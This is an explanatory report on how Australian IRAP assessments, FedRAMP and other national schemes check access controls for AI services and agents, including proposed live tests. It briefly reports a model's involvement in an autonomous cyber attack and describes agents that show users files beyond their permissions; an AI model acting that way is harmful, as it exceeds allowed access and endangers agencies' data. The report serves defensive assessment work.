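In 2022–23, 53 of 144 departments and agencies had no policy or no defined timeframe for removing access, according to AAP's *Auditor finds 'critical shortcomings' in cyber security*. At the Department of Defence, auditors found 1,451 users whose network access the department had not removed as required. iTnews' *Defence automates IT access removal for ex-employees* reports that Defence responded with a service that automatically deactivates accounts when somebody's employment ends or an account does not comply with the ISM. Automation suits an organisation that size, but it still depends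 on someone entering the correct end date.

A separate audit, published on 11 June 2026, examined the Department of Parliamentary Services, which has almost 5,000 users. Cyber Daily reports that the department did not meet the required standard for seven of the Essential Eight strategies, and that its compensating controls did not adequately cover all its systems. Earlier audits had found gaps in its identity management.

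### Survey figures across government

ASD surveys federal bodies every year, and its latest published results describe their position at 30 June 2025. 94 per cent of eligible bodies took part. The table shows the share that reported reaching Maturity Level 2 or higher.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
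| All eight strategies | 25% | 15% | 22% |

ASD attributes the fall in the overall figure after 2023 mainly to the higher standard it set in November of that year. The figure for multi-factor authentication fell most because Level 2 began to require a phishing-resistant method.

The figure for administrative privileges is the most useful here because that strategy includes the 45-day and 12-month limits. In 2025, 54 per cent of respondents failed to meet at least one of its requirements, though the survey results do not show which. The share of bodies providing annual training for privileged users also fell, from 51 to 45 per cent.

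The survey has almost no information about agents or ordinary users. Same-day removal, the 45-day limit for ordinary access, the six-monthly consent review and the agent register are outside the Essential Eight. ASD introduced the last two more than a year after the survey date. The next report, due by the end of 2026, will probably not cover them either if it keeps the same survey date.

In February, ASD (2026) announced that 92 per cent of government entities had rated their overall compliance with the PSPF as effective, and 79 per cent had done so for technology security. Yet ANAO reports that only one of the 22 large entities bound by the Level 2 requirement claimed full compliance at 30 June 2025, down from five a year earlier. The PSPF rating covers a wide range of security duties, so an agency can score well overall despite serious gaps in its access controls. The Essential Eight figures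 are more informative about access, even though agencies assess themselves.

Old accounts are also becoming a greater risk to agencies. In its rapid review after the Medicare portal incident, PM&C considered whether the government was preparing for a "substantially degraded cyber threat environment". It recommended that agencies assess how autonomous attackers might change their targets and routes of attack, and continue moving data into secure, centralised environments. Centralising data leaves fewer places to review, but one forgotten account may then give access to far more files. Agencies should therefore remove old access before they move the data, because the old permissions may otherwise move with it.

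## Assessing a service against the Australian manual

An Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) assessment should find weak access controls while an agency is still deciding whether to rely on a system. Auditors often find them only after the system has been running for years. An IRAP assessor checks the system against each control in the Australian Information Security Manual (ISM) and records which measures work, which don't, and the evidence for each finding.

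The assessment has no pass mark, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) doesn't certify anything at the end. A provider can truthfully say that a service with serious weaknesses has "completed" an IRAP assessment, because the assessor describes the weaknesses but leaves someone else to decide whether they matter.

### Who may assess

The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020), which ASD rewrote in June 2026, sets the requirements for assessors. ASD endorses individual assessors, who must be Australian citizens with at least a Negative Vetting 1 clearance. They also need two recognised security qualifications, five years' experience with frameworks such as the ISM, and at least 80 per cent in the exam at the end of a training course.

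Assessors find their own work, and ASD does not recommend them to clients or get involved in their fees. Each assessor sends ASD a conflict-of-interest declaration at least seven business days before starting an assessment, even if there is nothing to declare. An assessor has a conflict if they, or a company connected to them, helped build the system, wrote its documentation or advised on fixing its flaws, however long ago. ASD can stop the assessment or have someone else take over.

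IRAP assessors can assess outsourced services up to SECRET, under ISM-1570 for cloud services and ISM-1793 for managed services. At TOP SECRET, ISM-1972 and ISM-1971 reserve this work for ASD assessors or their delegates, so a vendor selling a frontier model service at that level can't simply hire an assessor from the public list. Services at every level must be assessed at least every 24 months.

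### Setting the boundary

The Australian Signals Directorate's *IRAP Common Assessment Framework* (2025) divides an assessment into four stages: planning, defining the boundary, assessing the controls and writing the report. The second stage deserves the closest attention from buyers of AI services, because the assessor doesn't test anything outside the boundary.

The assessment boundary contains everything the assessor examines. The authorisation boundary contains everything the authorising officer approves, and it can be smaller but not larger than the assessments it relies on. If an assessor examined 100 of a cloud operator's services, a department may approve ten of them, but it can't use the report to approve an AI feature that the operator left out of the assessment.

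The organisation may propose a boundary, but the assessor must check that it makes sense and justify each exclusion in the report. Under the framework, the provider's corporate network may belong inside the boundary if engineers use it to administer the service, since an attacker who controls an engineer's laptop could use it to reach the service. The report must also cover staff, equipment and data outside Australia, including metadata, so it should show whether overseas reviewers read flagged prompts.

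Assessments can build on one another. For the hypothetical department, one report would cover the cloud operator's region and model service, and another would cover the department's own chat application, 40 agents and permissions. If a software company supplied the chat application, that company's service would need its own report, between the other two. The department's assessor can rely on the operator's report for the lower layer but must include its relevant findings in the department's report, so that the authorising officer doesn't have to piece them together from separate documents.

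### What counts as evidence

Assessors examine documents and settings, interview people, and test whether a control works. The framework grades the resulting evidence from excellent to poor. The table applies these grades to ISM-1175, which prevents most privileged accounts from accessing the internet. The first example comes from the framework itself.

| Grade | What the assessor has | Example |
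|---|---|---|
| Excellent | First-hand proof that the control operates | The assessor tries to open an outside website from a privileged account |
| Good | Sight of the settings in the live system | The assessor looks up the web-access rules in the administrator's console |
| Fair | A copy of the settings | An administrator sends a screenshot of the rules |
| Poor | A statement | A policy says privileged accounts have no internet access |

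A document's length does not affect its grade as evidence. A forty-page policy that restates the control is still poor evidence, as is an administrator's assurance that the control is in place.

The framework describes an assessment of a control as basic, focused or comprehensive, based on both the quality of the evidence and how much it covers. An assessment that relies on poor evidence is no more than basic, even if it covers every account, and one that relies on excellent evidence from a tiny sample is only focused.

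Assessors should examine most components directly and use samples only to support that work. They can check each of the department's 25 administrators individually. The department's 3,000 staff sign in under one central policy, so an assessor can read the policy and then test a few accounts from each group that might have an exception, such as contractors or executives. The framework also calls for historical evidence, because a process may have started working only shortly before the assessment.

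### How assessors rate each control

ASD allows seven outcomes, and the assessor has to justify the one they choose. The examples here are invented and concern ISM-2133, which gives each AI agent its own identity.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The measure achieves the control's purpose | Each agent has its own identity in the live sign-in service |
| Alternate control | A different measure achieves the same purpose | An old platform can't issue identities, but a gateway attaches a verified agent number to every request |
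| Ineffective | The measure exists but falls short | Agents have separate names in the register but share an account |
| Not implemented | The organisation has left the measure out | An executive has accepted the risk of a shared account |
| No visibility | The assessor couldn't get adequate evidence | The supplier won't show how its platform creates identities |
| Not applicable | The control doesn't apply to this system | The service has no agents |
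| Not assessed | The assessor hasn't examined the control yet | Testing of the agent platform has not started |

If the organisation accepted a risk without putting an adequate alternative in place, the control remains "not implemented", even if an executive signed off on the risk. A planned upgrade doesn't improve the rating either, although the assessor may mention it.

The Australian Signals Directorate says authorising officers may consider treating "no visibility" as "ineffective". The vendor's internal access controls for a hosted frontier model could easily be rated "no visibility", and they are some of the controls that a customer most needs to understand. "Not applicable" can also hide a problem, because a vendor that leaves its AI assistant outside the boundary can mark the AI controls as not applicable and still sell the assistant with the rest of the product.

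### The report, the matrix and the decision

An assessment produces at least two documents, a report and a cloud controls matrix. Cybernion describes the report as the interpretation layer, written for authorising officers and other risk owners, and the matrix as the evidence layer, written for technical staff.

| Document | Main contents | Useful questions for an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | The boundary, a description of the system, strengths and weaknesses, limits on the testing, recommendations | Is the AI feature inside the boundary? Which edition of the ISM did the assessor use? |
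| Cloud controls matrix | A row for each control with its outcome, the division of responsibility, the test method and the quality of the evidence | Did anyone test agent and provider access, or did the assessor only read a policy? |

The department needs both the report and the matrix, because the report might describe identity management as a strength while the matrix shows that the assessor based that view on a design document.

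The report also includes the provider's advice on settings customers should change. The framework's examples are a "lockbox", which blocks the provider's administrators from accessing data until the customer agrees, and a region lock, which keeps data in Australia. A control may work only if the customer switches on such a setting, so these settings belong on the department's list to configure before launch.

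Assessors may describe what could happen if an attacker exploited a weakness, but they are not allowed to rate the risk or declare a system compliant. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2024), customers have to read the report, judge the controls, and decide whether the remaining risk falls within their organisation's risk appetite.

The authorising officer considers the assessment as part of a larger package. Cybernion lists the system security plan and the incident response plan among the other documents, and says the security plan must describe the system as it is on the day of authorisation. An AI service may have gained a new model and several new tools since the assessor began, and the plan would have to cover them.

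Suppose the matrix for the hypothetical department's model service rates most sign-in controls as effective but lists "no visibility" for who can read flagged prompts. The officer could refuse the service, limit it to OFFICIAL information, or approve it at PROTECTED on condition that the operator turns off human review. Another department might make a different choice from the same report without necessarily being wrong, because its files and alternatives may differ.

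Only an agency's authorising officer can authorise a platform to handle government data, but publicity about IRAP often obscures this. *Darktrace completes IRAP assessments for key products* (Bushell-Embling, 2026), for example, states that the assessment "authorises the platform to handle government data" up to PROTECTED. ASD's approved marketing sentence states only that an organisation has completed an assessment of a named system against the controls for a named classification. Microsoft's announcement, *2026 Independent IRAP Assessments of Microsoft's Azure, Dynamics365 and Microsoft 365* (Anderson, 2026), is more accurate, explaining that IRAP is neither a certification nor a pass-or-fail exercise.

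### Testing four access controls

The framework doesn't set out test procedures for AI services, so an assessor has to design the tests. The tests in the table would suit the hypothetical department.

| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Live test | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sign-in | The live sign-in policy, its exceptions, and each person's registered sign-in methods | Using a test account that has a security key, try to sign in with a text-message code, then through the AI application's own password page | A screenshot showing that multi-factor authentication is "on" |
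| Agent identity | The agent register, a fresh list of live identities, and a week of tool-call logs | Have an agent request a folder that its user can't open, then reuse an expired token | A spreadsheet of 40 agent names |
| Provider access | The contract, the approved tools and time windows, and logs of recent support visits | Have the provider's engineer try to connect outside the window, then try to delete a log entry | "Our staff have no standing access to customer data" |
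| Account removal | End dates from the personnel system and closing times from every system that holds an account | Disable a test account during a session and see whether the session and its API key still work | A leaving checklist signed by a manager |

The screenshot in the first row could be genuine without showing whether the method resists phishing, whether a weaker method still works, or whether the application has a second way in. The assessor should also leave a session idle for more than 15 minutes and check that resuming it requires every authentication factor.

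Much of the work of assessing agents is comparing lists. If the register has 40 entries and the sign-in service has 43 live agent identities, someone must explain the extra three. The assessor can then pick an action from the log, such as reading a contract, and try to trace it to one agent and the employee who invoked it. If all the agents use the same account, the assessor can trace the action only to that account, even if the register looks complete.

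The provider may be right that its engineers have no standing access, but they could still get temporary accounts every day. The assessor should ask how many times employees of the provider or its subcontractors read customer text, including retained prompts, in the past year, and request the records behind that number. The matrix may have no obvious row for the answer, but the assessor can still include it in the report as a limitation or a weakness.

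Account removal is the easiest of the four to test thoroughly. Suppose the department was late closing 18 of the 360 accounts of people who left last year. An assessor who checked a random sample of 30 departures would have about a one-in-five chance of missing all 18. Software can compare all 360 end dates with the closing times, so the assessor has little reason to rely on a sample. The assessor should repeat the comparison for the AI application's own user list.

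In a live test, an assessor who tries to make an agent open a forbidden folder may succeed, so the folder should contain dummy files. The provider has to agree to any test on its own systems. If it refuses, the right outcome is probably "no visibility", even if its written procedures are excellent.

### Published assessments of AI services

Companies usually announce that a service has been assessed but share the findings only with customers. The table draws on Anderson's announcement for Microsoft; Chang's *2026 Phase 1a IRAP report is now available on AWS Artifact* (2026) and the July scope list from AWS; compliance tables from Google Cloud and OpenAI (*Product compliance status*, 2026); Lagonsin's *Harvey wins IRAP assessment for Australian government* (2026); and information from Salesforce. H2O.ai sells a platform for building AI systems, and Harvey sells AI tools for lawyers.

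| Service | IRAP assessment | Was the AI in scope? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, Dynamics 365 and Microsoft 365 | PROTECTED, announced in March 2026 | The announcement names no AI feature | The assessor, Neon Cloud; reports are on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal |
| Amazon Bedrock | PROTECTED, completed in June 2026 | Yes, apart from Bedrock Marketplace; AgentCore, for running agents, is also in scope | The list of services; the report is on AWS Artifact |
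| Google's Gemini services | Unclear | Google's July 2026 table lists Gemini under other standards and has no IRAP column | No clear public statement on Gemini |
| OpenAI's own services | None listed | OpenAI's July 2026 table doesn't mention IRAP | The other standards that each product meets |
| Anthropic's own services | No public announcement found | Unknown | Nothing on IRAP |
| H2O AI Cloud | PROTECTED, announced in September 2026 | Yes, including generative AI and agents | The edition, March 2026 |
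| Harvey | PROTECTED, reported in November 2026 | The product is itself an AI application | Neither the edition nor the assessor |
| Salesforce Agentforce | PROTECTED-level controls | Yes, the product runs AI agents | The fact of the assessment |

Microsoft's announcement covers platforms with hundreds of features. A department that wants Copilot or an OpenAI model on Azure should look for it by name in the full report. If it isn't there, the department shouldn't assume the assessor tested it just because it appears in the same menu as email.

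The position on Bedrock is clearer, but a feature can be "in scope" there before any assessor has examined it. AWS treats generally available features of a listed service as in scope unless it excludes them, and tests new ones at the next opportunity. A model added to Bedrock the day after an assessment ends can therefore count as in scope. New terms can also take effect before an assessor has examined them. Between June and October 2026, after the assessor had finished, AWS changed who reviews flagged Fable 5 prompts, so the June report provides no evidence of whether the new arrangement works.

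It is less clear whether Google's Gemini has been assessed at PROTECTED. iTnews' *Google Cloud, Workspace can now carry protected Australian govt data* reported an earlier assessment of both platforms at that level, but this doesn't establish that it covered Gemini. Google's table has no IRAP column, which isn't evidence either way because the table covers other standards. An agency should ask Google for the current IRAP report and check whether it lists the exact Gemini service the agency plans to use.

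Government agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud operator that has an assessment, but that assessment covers only the operator's service. A report on Bedrock doesn't show who can access prompts on OpenAI's own API. A vendor could have an assessment it hasn't announced and share the report privately, but without that report a department has no IRAP evidence to support using the vendor's own service at PROTECTED.

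Salesforce's and Harvey's assessments are also limited in scope if the product sends prompts to another company's model. Readers of those reports should find the model vendor on the system diagram and check which assessment covers it.

### The gap between editions

Because the ISM changes every quarter, a report can fall well behind the manual during the 24 months in which an agency may rely on it.

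The Australian Signals Directorate requires assessors to use the latest edition of its manual when they begin work. They can switch if a new edition comes out, and can never be more than one edition behind. If their edition is out of date when they finish testing the controls, they must also do a delta assessment, which covers the differences between that edition and the newest one.

For an assessment that began in May 2026, the outcome depends on when the testing ended:

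| Control testing ended | What the assessor tested | What the assessment missed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, before the June edition | March edition | The June controls on AI applications and the September controls on agents |
| August | March edition, plus a delta against June | The September controls on agents |
| October | September edition, because two editions had come out since the start | Neither set |

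The first case leaves the largest gap. The assessor would have had no reason to check whether the application requires human approval for risky actions, since ISM-2113 didn't exist. The report would also have no row for separate agent identities, the agent register, or the rule that combines the user's permissions with the agent's. An agency could still rely on the report until late May 2028, when ASD would have published eight newer editions of the manual on its normal schedule.

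Finishing later would narrow the gap, so a vendor that hurries gets a report with older content. An agency comparing two services should give more weight to the edition and the date testing ended than to the date of the press release.

Real assessments show the same problem. H2O.ai announced its assessment against the March 2026 edition on 2 September, the day before ASD published the agent controls. The assessment of 6clicks, a compliance software supplier, ran from May to July 2025 and overlapped with the release of the June edition (6clicks, 2025).

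The AWS case is more puzzling because, according to Chang, the assessor finished in June 2026, but the documentation pack addresses the September 2025 edition. At least two newer editions had come out by then, in December and March, and the framework would normally require the assessor to move to one of them. The report may contain a delta assessment that the announcement doesn't mention, or the announcement may refer only to the edition behind the supporting guidance. A department should ask which edition the assessment covers, because the September 2025 edition has none of the AI controls that ASD added that December.

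A newer edition of the manual doesn't cancel an existing authorisation. Cybernion explains that an assessment measures a service against the edition used at the time, and the authorising officer accepted the risk on that basis. This rule is sensible because the manual changes every quarter, and hardly any service could otherwise stay authorised. But the officer accepted the risks described in the assessment report, which may not have included an AI agent with a shared account.

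### What an agency can do before the next assessment

An agency can address most of the agent controls itself. The hypothetical department, for example, can create separate identities, complete the register and test its agents' permissions. The provider's cooperation matters for measures built into the service, such as binding session cookies to a device or keeping logs of its engineers' visits.

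The department should therefore go through the change papers published since the assessment and sort the new controls by who can implement them. Its own staff can test the first group straight away. For the rest, it has several ways to get evidence:

- It can ask for an addendum. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) encourages cloud providers to keep their reports accurate and lets them add addendums that record changes.
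- It can use its contractual right to verify security (ISM-1571) and ask the provider to demonstrate a control on a video call.
- It can have an IRAP assessor examine only the changes. The assessor would identify what is new, work out which older controls it affects, recheck those, and then test the new feature.
- It can combine its request with those of other customers, since a provider is more likely to pay for an extra assessment if ten agencies want it.

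An addendum needs the same scrutiny as any other evidence. One stating only that the provider "supports" separate agent identities amounts to a policy statement. A short demonstration in the live system would be better evidence, even without an assessor present.

Cybernion reports that agencies increasingly expect providers to follow new editions between assessments. That expectation is easier to enforce if the department writes it into the contract, with a deadline for each new edition. Sixty days would give a provider time to read the changes and explain which of its controls fall short, and would leave a month before the next edition.

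Until the evidence arrives, the authorising officer can limit the permission to operate, for example to read-only agents. The officer should also name the events that require a reassessment before the 24 months end, such as a new model, a new outside connection or a change in the vendor's retention terms.

### Criticisms of the programme

The company selling a service often chooses and pays the assessor, who may hope for more work from the same client. This can weaken an assessment even if nobody falsifies a result. For example, the assessor can accept a screenshot where a live test was possible, or agree to an assessment boundary that leaves out a problematic feature.

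The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responds mainly by checking the assessors. Its *IRAP Quality Assurance Framework* (2026) lets ASD demand any report, and assessors can't sign a non-disclosure agreement that would prevent this. ASD rates deficiencies in an assessor's work as minor, moderate or severe. A severe deficiency could mislead an authorising officer, so the assessor must correct the report at once or add to it. Assessors who repeatedly fall short can lose their endorsement permanently.

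New assessors have to send ASD all their reports until it is satisfied with their work. After that, most must submit at least two assessments for review every two years to renew their membership. These checks make careless work risky for assessors, but ASD doesn't promise to review every report, and a reviewer who doesn't know the product well may not notice a missing AI feature, so the buyer still has to read the evidence column. A department that finds a report thin should tell ASD, since customer feedback can lead to a closer technical review.

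Another complaint is that outsiders can't read the reports. Some reports in Salesforce's online compliance library need a password from the company's account team. The Australian Signals Directorate "strongly encourages" vendors to share reports and matrices with potential government customers, but doesn't require them to. Government bodies that provide services to other agencies must share theirs.

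Vendors have a fair reason to withhold a list of untested and ineffective controls, which would help an attacker, but that doesn't justify withholding basic facts about the assessment. A vendor could publish the assessor's name, the edition of the manual, the testing dates, and the features inside and outside the boundary without exposing any weaknesses. Lagonsin's report on Harvey lacks the assessor's name and the edition, and a buyer at a small water utility might not know to ask for them.

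For AI, the most serious criticism is that an assessment describes a service at only one point in time. Samples of past activity help, since they can show that a department removed accounts promptly throughout the year, not just before the assessment. They are little help in predicting the future of a service whose model, tools and retention terms may all change within a few months. Shortening the 24-month limit would help a little, but even a yearly assessment would miss most of those changes and spend assessors' time on parts of the system that stay the same. Smaller assessments after each important change would be a better use of the money, and the framework already provides a method for them.

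## Assessments in the United States and other countries

The United States is replacing periodic security reports with evidence that software collects continuously. This affects Australian agencies because an American vendor may offer them US evidence but no IRAP report.

### FedRAMP and the defence impact levels

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) examines cloud services so that many federal agencies can reuse one assessment. It began in 2011, and the General Services Administration runs it. Congress gave it a new legal basis at the end of 2022. In July 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told it to automate its reviews and stop encouraging companies to build separate government versions of their products, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*.

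As with IRAP, the customer decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says many people mistook a "FedRAMP authorization" for acceptance of the risk across the whole government. FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification, and each agency still issues its own authorisation to operate. Certification classes have also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels, though many vendors still use the old names. Classes B, C and D broadly correspond to those three levels, and Class A is below them.

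The Defense Department adds its own impact levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency grants:

- IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.
- IL4 covers controlled unclassified information.
- IL5 covers more sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 covers information classified Secret.

None of these levels is equivalent to PROTECTED, because the two systems define harm differently and require different controls. A High rating therefore does not show that a service is suitable for PROTECTED.

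### Access rules in SP 800-53

FedRAMP is based on NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53. The catalogue's most relevant families here are Access Control (AC), and Identification and Authentication (IA). Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, AC-02, on managing accounts, requires an organisation to review its accounts but leaves the frequency blank (FedRAMP, *Access Control (AC)*).

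FedRAMP used to set most of the values left blank in the security controls. At the Moderate level, it required quarterly reviews of privileged accounts and annual reviews of other accounts. In June 2026, it announced that providers would choose nearly all these values themselves. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs* (2026) argues that a minimum requirement also becomes the most a provider will promise, because a provider required to do something every 30 days has no incentive to commit to doing it more often, even if it already does it daily.

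That is probably true of what providers write down, but the change makes services harder to compare. One provider might review its administrators monthly and another yearly, yet both could hold the same certification. Agencies now have to look up the interval for each service.

FedRAMP kept its rule on sign-in. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* requires multi-factor authentication to be phishing-resistant, for ordinary accounts as well as privileged ones.

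The catalogue covers AI agents only indirectly. IA-02 requires an organisation to link each user's identity to the processes acting on that user's behalf, so an investigator could trace an agent's action to an employee. Unlike Australia's ISM-2133, IA-02 does not require the agent to have its own identity. Another control in the catalogue, AC-03(02), requires two people to approve a sensitive command, but no FedRAMP baseline includes it.

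### From documents to automated evidence

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older route, a provider usually needs an agency sponsor. The provider writes a long security plan, an independent assessor tests the service and writes a report, and FedRAMP reviews both. The provider then submits regular scans for software flaws.

This process can fail even when reviewers notice a problem. In 2024, federal reviewers criticised Microsoft for lacking detailed security documentation for a large cloud product. For years, the company had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. FedRAMP approved the product anyway, as Dudley and Burke reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (2026).

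The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, is based on key security indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service achieves. The provider decides how to meet each one and builds automated checks to show that it does. For the indicator on least privilege, for example, AWS suggests using evidence from a tool that finds unused permissions. A provider could run the tool every night and treat any administrator permission unused for 30 days as a failure.

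FedRAMP tested the approach at the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. It received 14 qualifying submissions and had authorised the first group and six more providers by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). The route opened to providers generally that summer, with applications for Classes B and C accepted from 31 August (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). The AI search company Perplexity was the first to gain Class C through the full process (Will, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, 2026).

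FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, though existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. It opened the 20x route in June 2026 but had not yet begun a pilot for Class D, the successor to High.

At Class C, an independent assessor still examines every indicator at least once a year. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor first verifies that the provider built what it described, then validates that the measure works. For a firewall, the assessor checks the rules and then tests whether it blocks traffic. Assessors may not rely on documents and screenshots alone, whereas an IRAP assessor could accept such evidence and grade it as fair or poor.

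FedRAMP gives assessors more freedom to offer advice than IRAP does. Under FedRAMP, assessors may suggest security improvements during the assessment unless this would probably compromise their objectivity. Under IRAP, an assessor who has advised on fixing a system's flaws has a conflict of interest. The FedRAMP rule should get flaws fixed sooner, but assessors may later have to judge their own suggestions.

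### What the indicators ask about access

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has six indicators on identity and access. The Australian controls in the table are the closest matches, not official equivalents.

| Indicator | What the provider must achieve | Closest ISM controls |
|---|---|---|
| Automating Account Management | Automation securely manages all accounts, roles and groups from creation to removal | ISM-0430, ISM-1404 |
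| Adopting Passwordless Methods | Users sign in without passwords where feasible, and otherwise with strong passwords and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | ISM-1872, ISM-1682 |
| Ensuring Least Privilege | Each user or device can reach only what it needs | ISM-1852 |
| Authorizing Just-in-Time | User and non-user accounts get limited rights only when they need them | ISM-1649, ISM-2156 |
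| Securing Non-User Authentication | Services and other non-user accounts authenticate securely | ISM-2141, ISM-2142, ISM-2143 |
| Responding to Suspicious Activity | The provider disables or secures privileged accounts that show suspicious activity | ISM-1591 |

None of the six sets a deadline in days. An Australian assessor can ask whether an account was closed on the day its user left, while an American assessor checks the provider's process against the interval the provider chose.

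The two indicators on non-user accounts should cover AI agents, but they don't require a register of agents, a named owner for each, or human approval of sensitive actions. They also don't include ISM-2157's rule limiting an agent to what both its task and its user's access allow. A provider could therefore meet all six indicators while running an agent that shows users files they could not open themselves.

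Other indicators require automatic key rotation and tamper-resistant central logs. Strict limits on who can read the logs are optional. This is a serious gap for AI services, because their logs may contain whole prompts.

### Frontier models with US approval

The table shows the main approvals as of late 2026.

| Service | Approval | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API for FedRAMP | 20x Moderate | OpenAI |
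| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, AWS GovCloud | High, IL4 and IL5 | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Up to High and IL5 | Google |
| Claude for Government | High | Anthropic |
| Gemini for Government | High and IL5 | Google |

OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April. The approved products are separate versions with fewer features. As of November, ChatGPT on the web supported only its chat mode, and the API lacked OpenAI's specialised models for images, speech and the life sciences, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. The desktop version offered more, including a coding agent and automations.

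Some of the differences affect access directly:

- API requests must go to a dedicated government address, which rejects customers without a FedRAMP account.
- Agencies manage membership of ChatGPT and of the API separately, so they have to remove a departing employee from both.
- In October, the command-line coding tool worked only with an API key, as OpenAI then explained. The agency's single sign-on therefore did not protect it.
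- Web search uses OpenAI's stored copy of the web. This resembles the nightly copy that an Australian department might make to comply with ISM-2112, except that the vendor holds the copy and receives the queries.

In August, OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the government version of ChatGPT. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) notes that this came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyber attack. The FedRAMP approval was still valid because FedRAMP examines how a provider protects its service and does not test how a model behaves when someone gives it tools.

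Most of the higher approvals came through cloud operators. In June 2025, AWS gained High, IL4 and IL5 approval for Claude in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* lists Meta's Llama models under the same approval. Anthropic (2025) described these levels as the highest for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Google is both the vendor and the cloud operator for Gemini. The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil platform with Gemini for Government in December 2025.

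Anthropic now also offers an application, Claude for Government, at the High level. The company added Claude Fable 5.1 to it in September (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

Security approval for a product does not require anyone to buy it. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In a separate case, a judge had found that the Pentagon acted illegally against the company for its criticism of AI use (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The label could keep Claude out of defence projects that require IL5 controls, even though it is not a judgement on whether those controls work.

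### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay adapts SP 800-53 to one kind of system by selecting controls and explaining how to apply them. NIST plans five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents that work together. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) has had that title since October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

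The agent overlays could answer questions that the catalogue leaves open, such as whether IA-02 requires an agent to have its own identifier. But when NIST updated the project's page in October, the only overlay text there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. An American agency deploying agents today would learn more from the joint guide of May 2026 or the Australian controls.

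### New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada

New Zealand agencies assess their own systems against the NZISM. A certification authority, usually the agency's chief information security officer, confirms that the controls are in place, and the agency head or a delegate then accepts the remaining risk. Agencies normally repeat this every two years, and at least every three. New Zealand has no scheme quite like IRAP, so an agency buying an AI service examines the provider's audit reports itself. The manual's chapters on cloud services and privileged access apply to provider staff, but editions up to 2025 have no controls specific to AI agents.

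In the United Kingdom, departments assess their critical systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), and an independent reviewer checks the result. The government launched this process, GovAssure, in 2023 to review departments every year. In critical sectors, regulators use the framework and set their own timetables. Assessments rate each CAF outcome as achieved, partly achieved or not achieved. The principle on identity and access covers "automated functions" as well as users, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. Version 4.0, from August 2025, adds material on AI risks throughout. The outcomes on suppliers and privileged users cover provider staff. The framework is used to assess organisations, so there is no CAF certificate for a department to request from an AI vendor.

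The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assesses cloud providers itself. It compares their existing audit reports, which providers typically renew every year, with a set of controls for information up to Protected B, a Canadian category for sensitive but unclassified information. Departments use the Centre's findings when they authorise their own systems. Canada's catalogue of controls closely follows NIST's, so it treats an agent as a process that acts for a user and covers provider staff through general rules on outside personnel.

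| Country | Who assesses | Against what | How often | AI agents | Provider staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | An IRAP assessor, or ASD at TOP SECRET | ISM | At least every 24 months | Named | Specific controls on tools, times and logs |
| United States | An independent assessor; FedRAMP reviews the result | Key security indicators or SP 800-53 | Yearly at Class C, with automated checks in between | Covered as non-user accounts | General rules; stricter ones for defence |
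| New Zealand | The agency | NZISM | About every two years | No specific controls in editions up to 2025 | General cloud and privileged-access rules |
| United Kingdom | The department, then an independent reviewer; regulators in critical sectors | CAF | Yearly aim for departments; varies elsewhere | Covered as automated functions | Supplier and privileged-user outcomes |
| Canada | The Cyber Centre, for cloud providers | A control profile for Protected B | On joining, then as providers renew audit reports | Covered as processes acting for users | General rules on outside personnel |

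Australia is the most specific about agents and provider staff, while the United States checks more often. A buyer would benefit from both, but no country in the table offers both yet.

### Using American evidence at PROTECTED

If a vendor with a 20x Moderate certification wants to sell its model service to the hypothetical department, it still needs an IRAP assessment, which the PSPF requires for outsourced services at this level. The vendor can reuse some of the evidence from its certification.

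The first step is to establish which service the evidence describes. OpenAI's US approval, for example, covers a government version with its own address and fewer features, while an Australian agency would probably use a commercial service in another region. The two services may share engineers and an internal sign-in system, but assessment results for the government version don't show how the commercial one is configured.

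If the two services do share their internal systems, the evidence might divide like this:

| Access evidence | What the vendor can reuse | What it must produce anew |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' sign-in | Proof that the shared system requires phishing-resistant authentication | Tests that weaker methods are off (ISM-2011) and idle sessions lock after 15 minutes (ISM-0428) |
| Engineers' temporary rights | The design, and logs of past use | Limits on tools, addresses and times that the department has approved (ISM-2124) |
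| Account removal | Every leaver's end date and account closing time | A comparison with Australian deadlines, including same-day removal |
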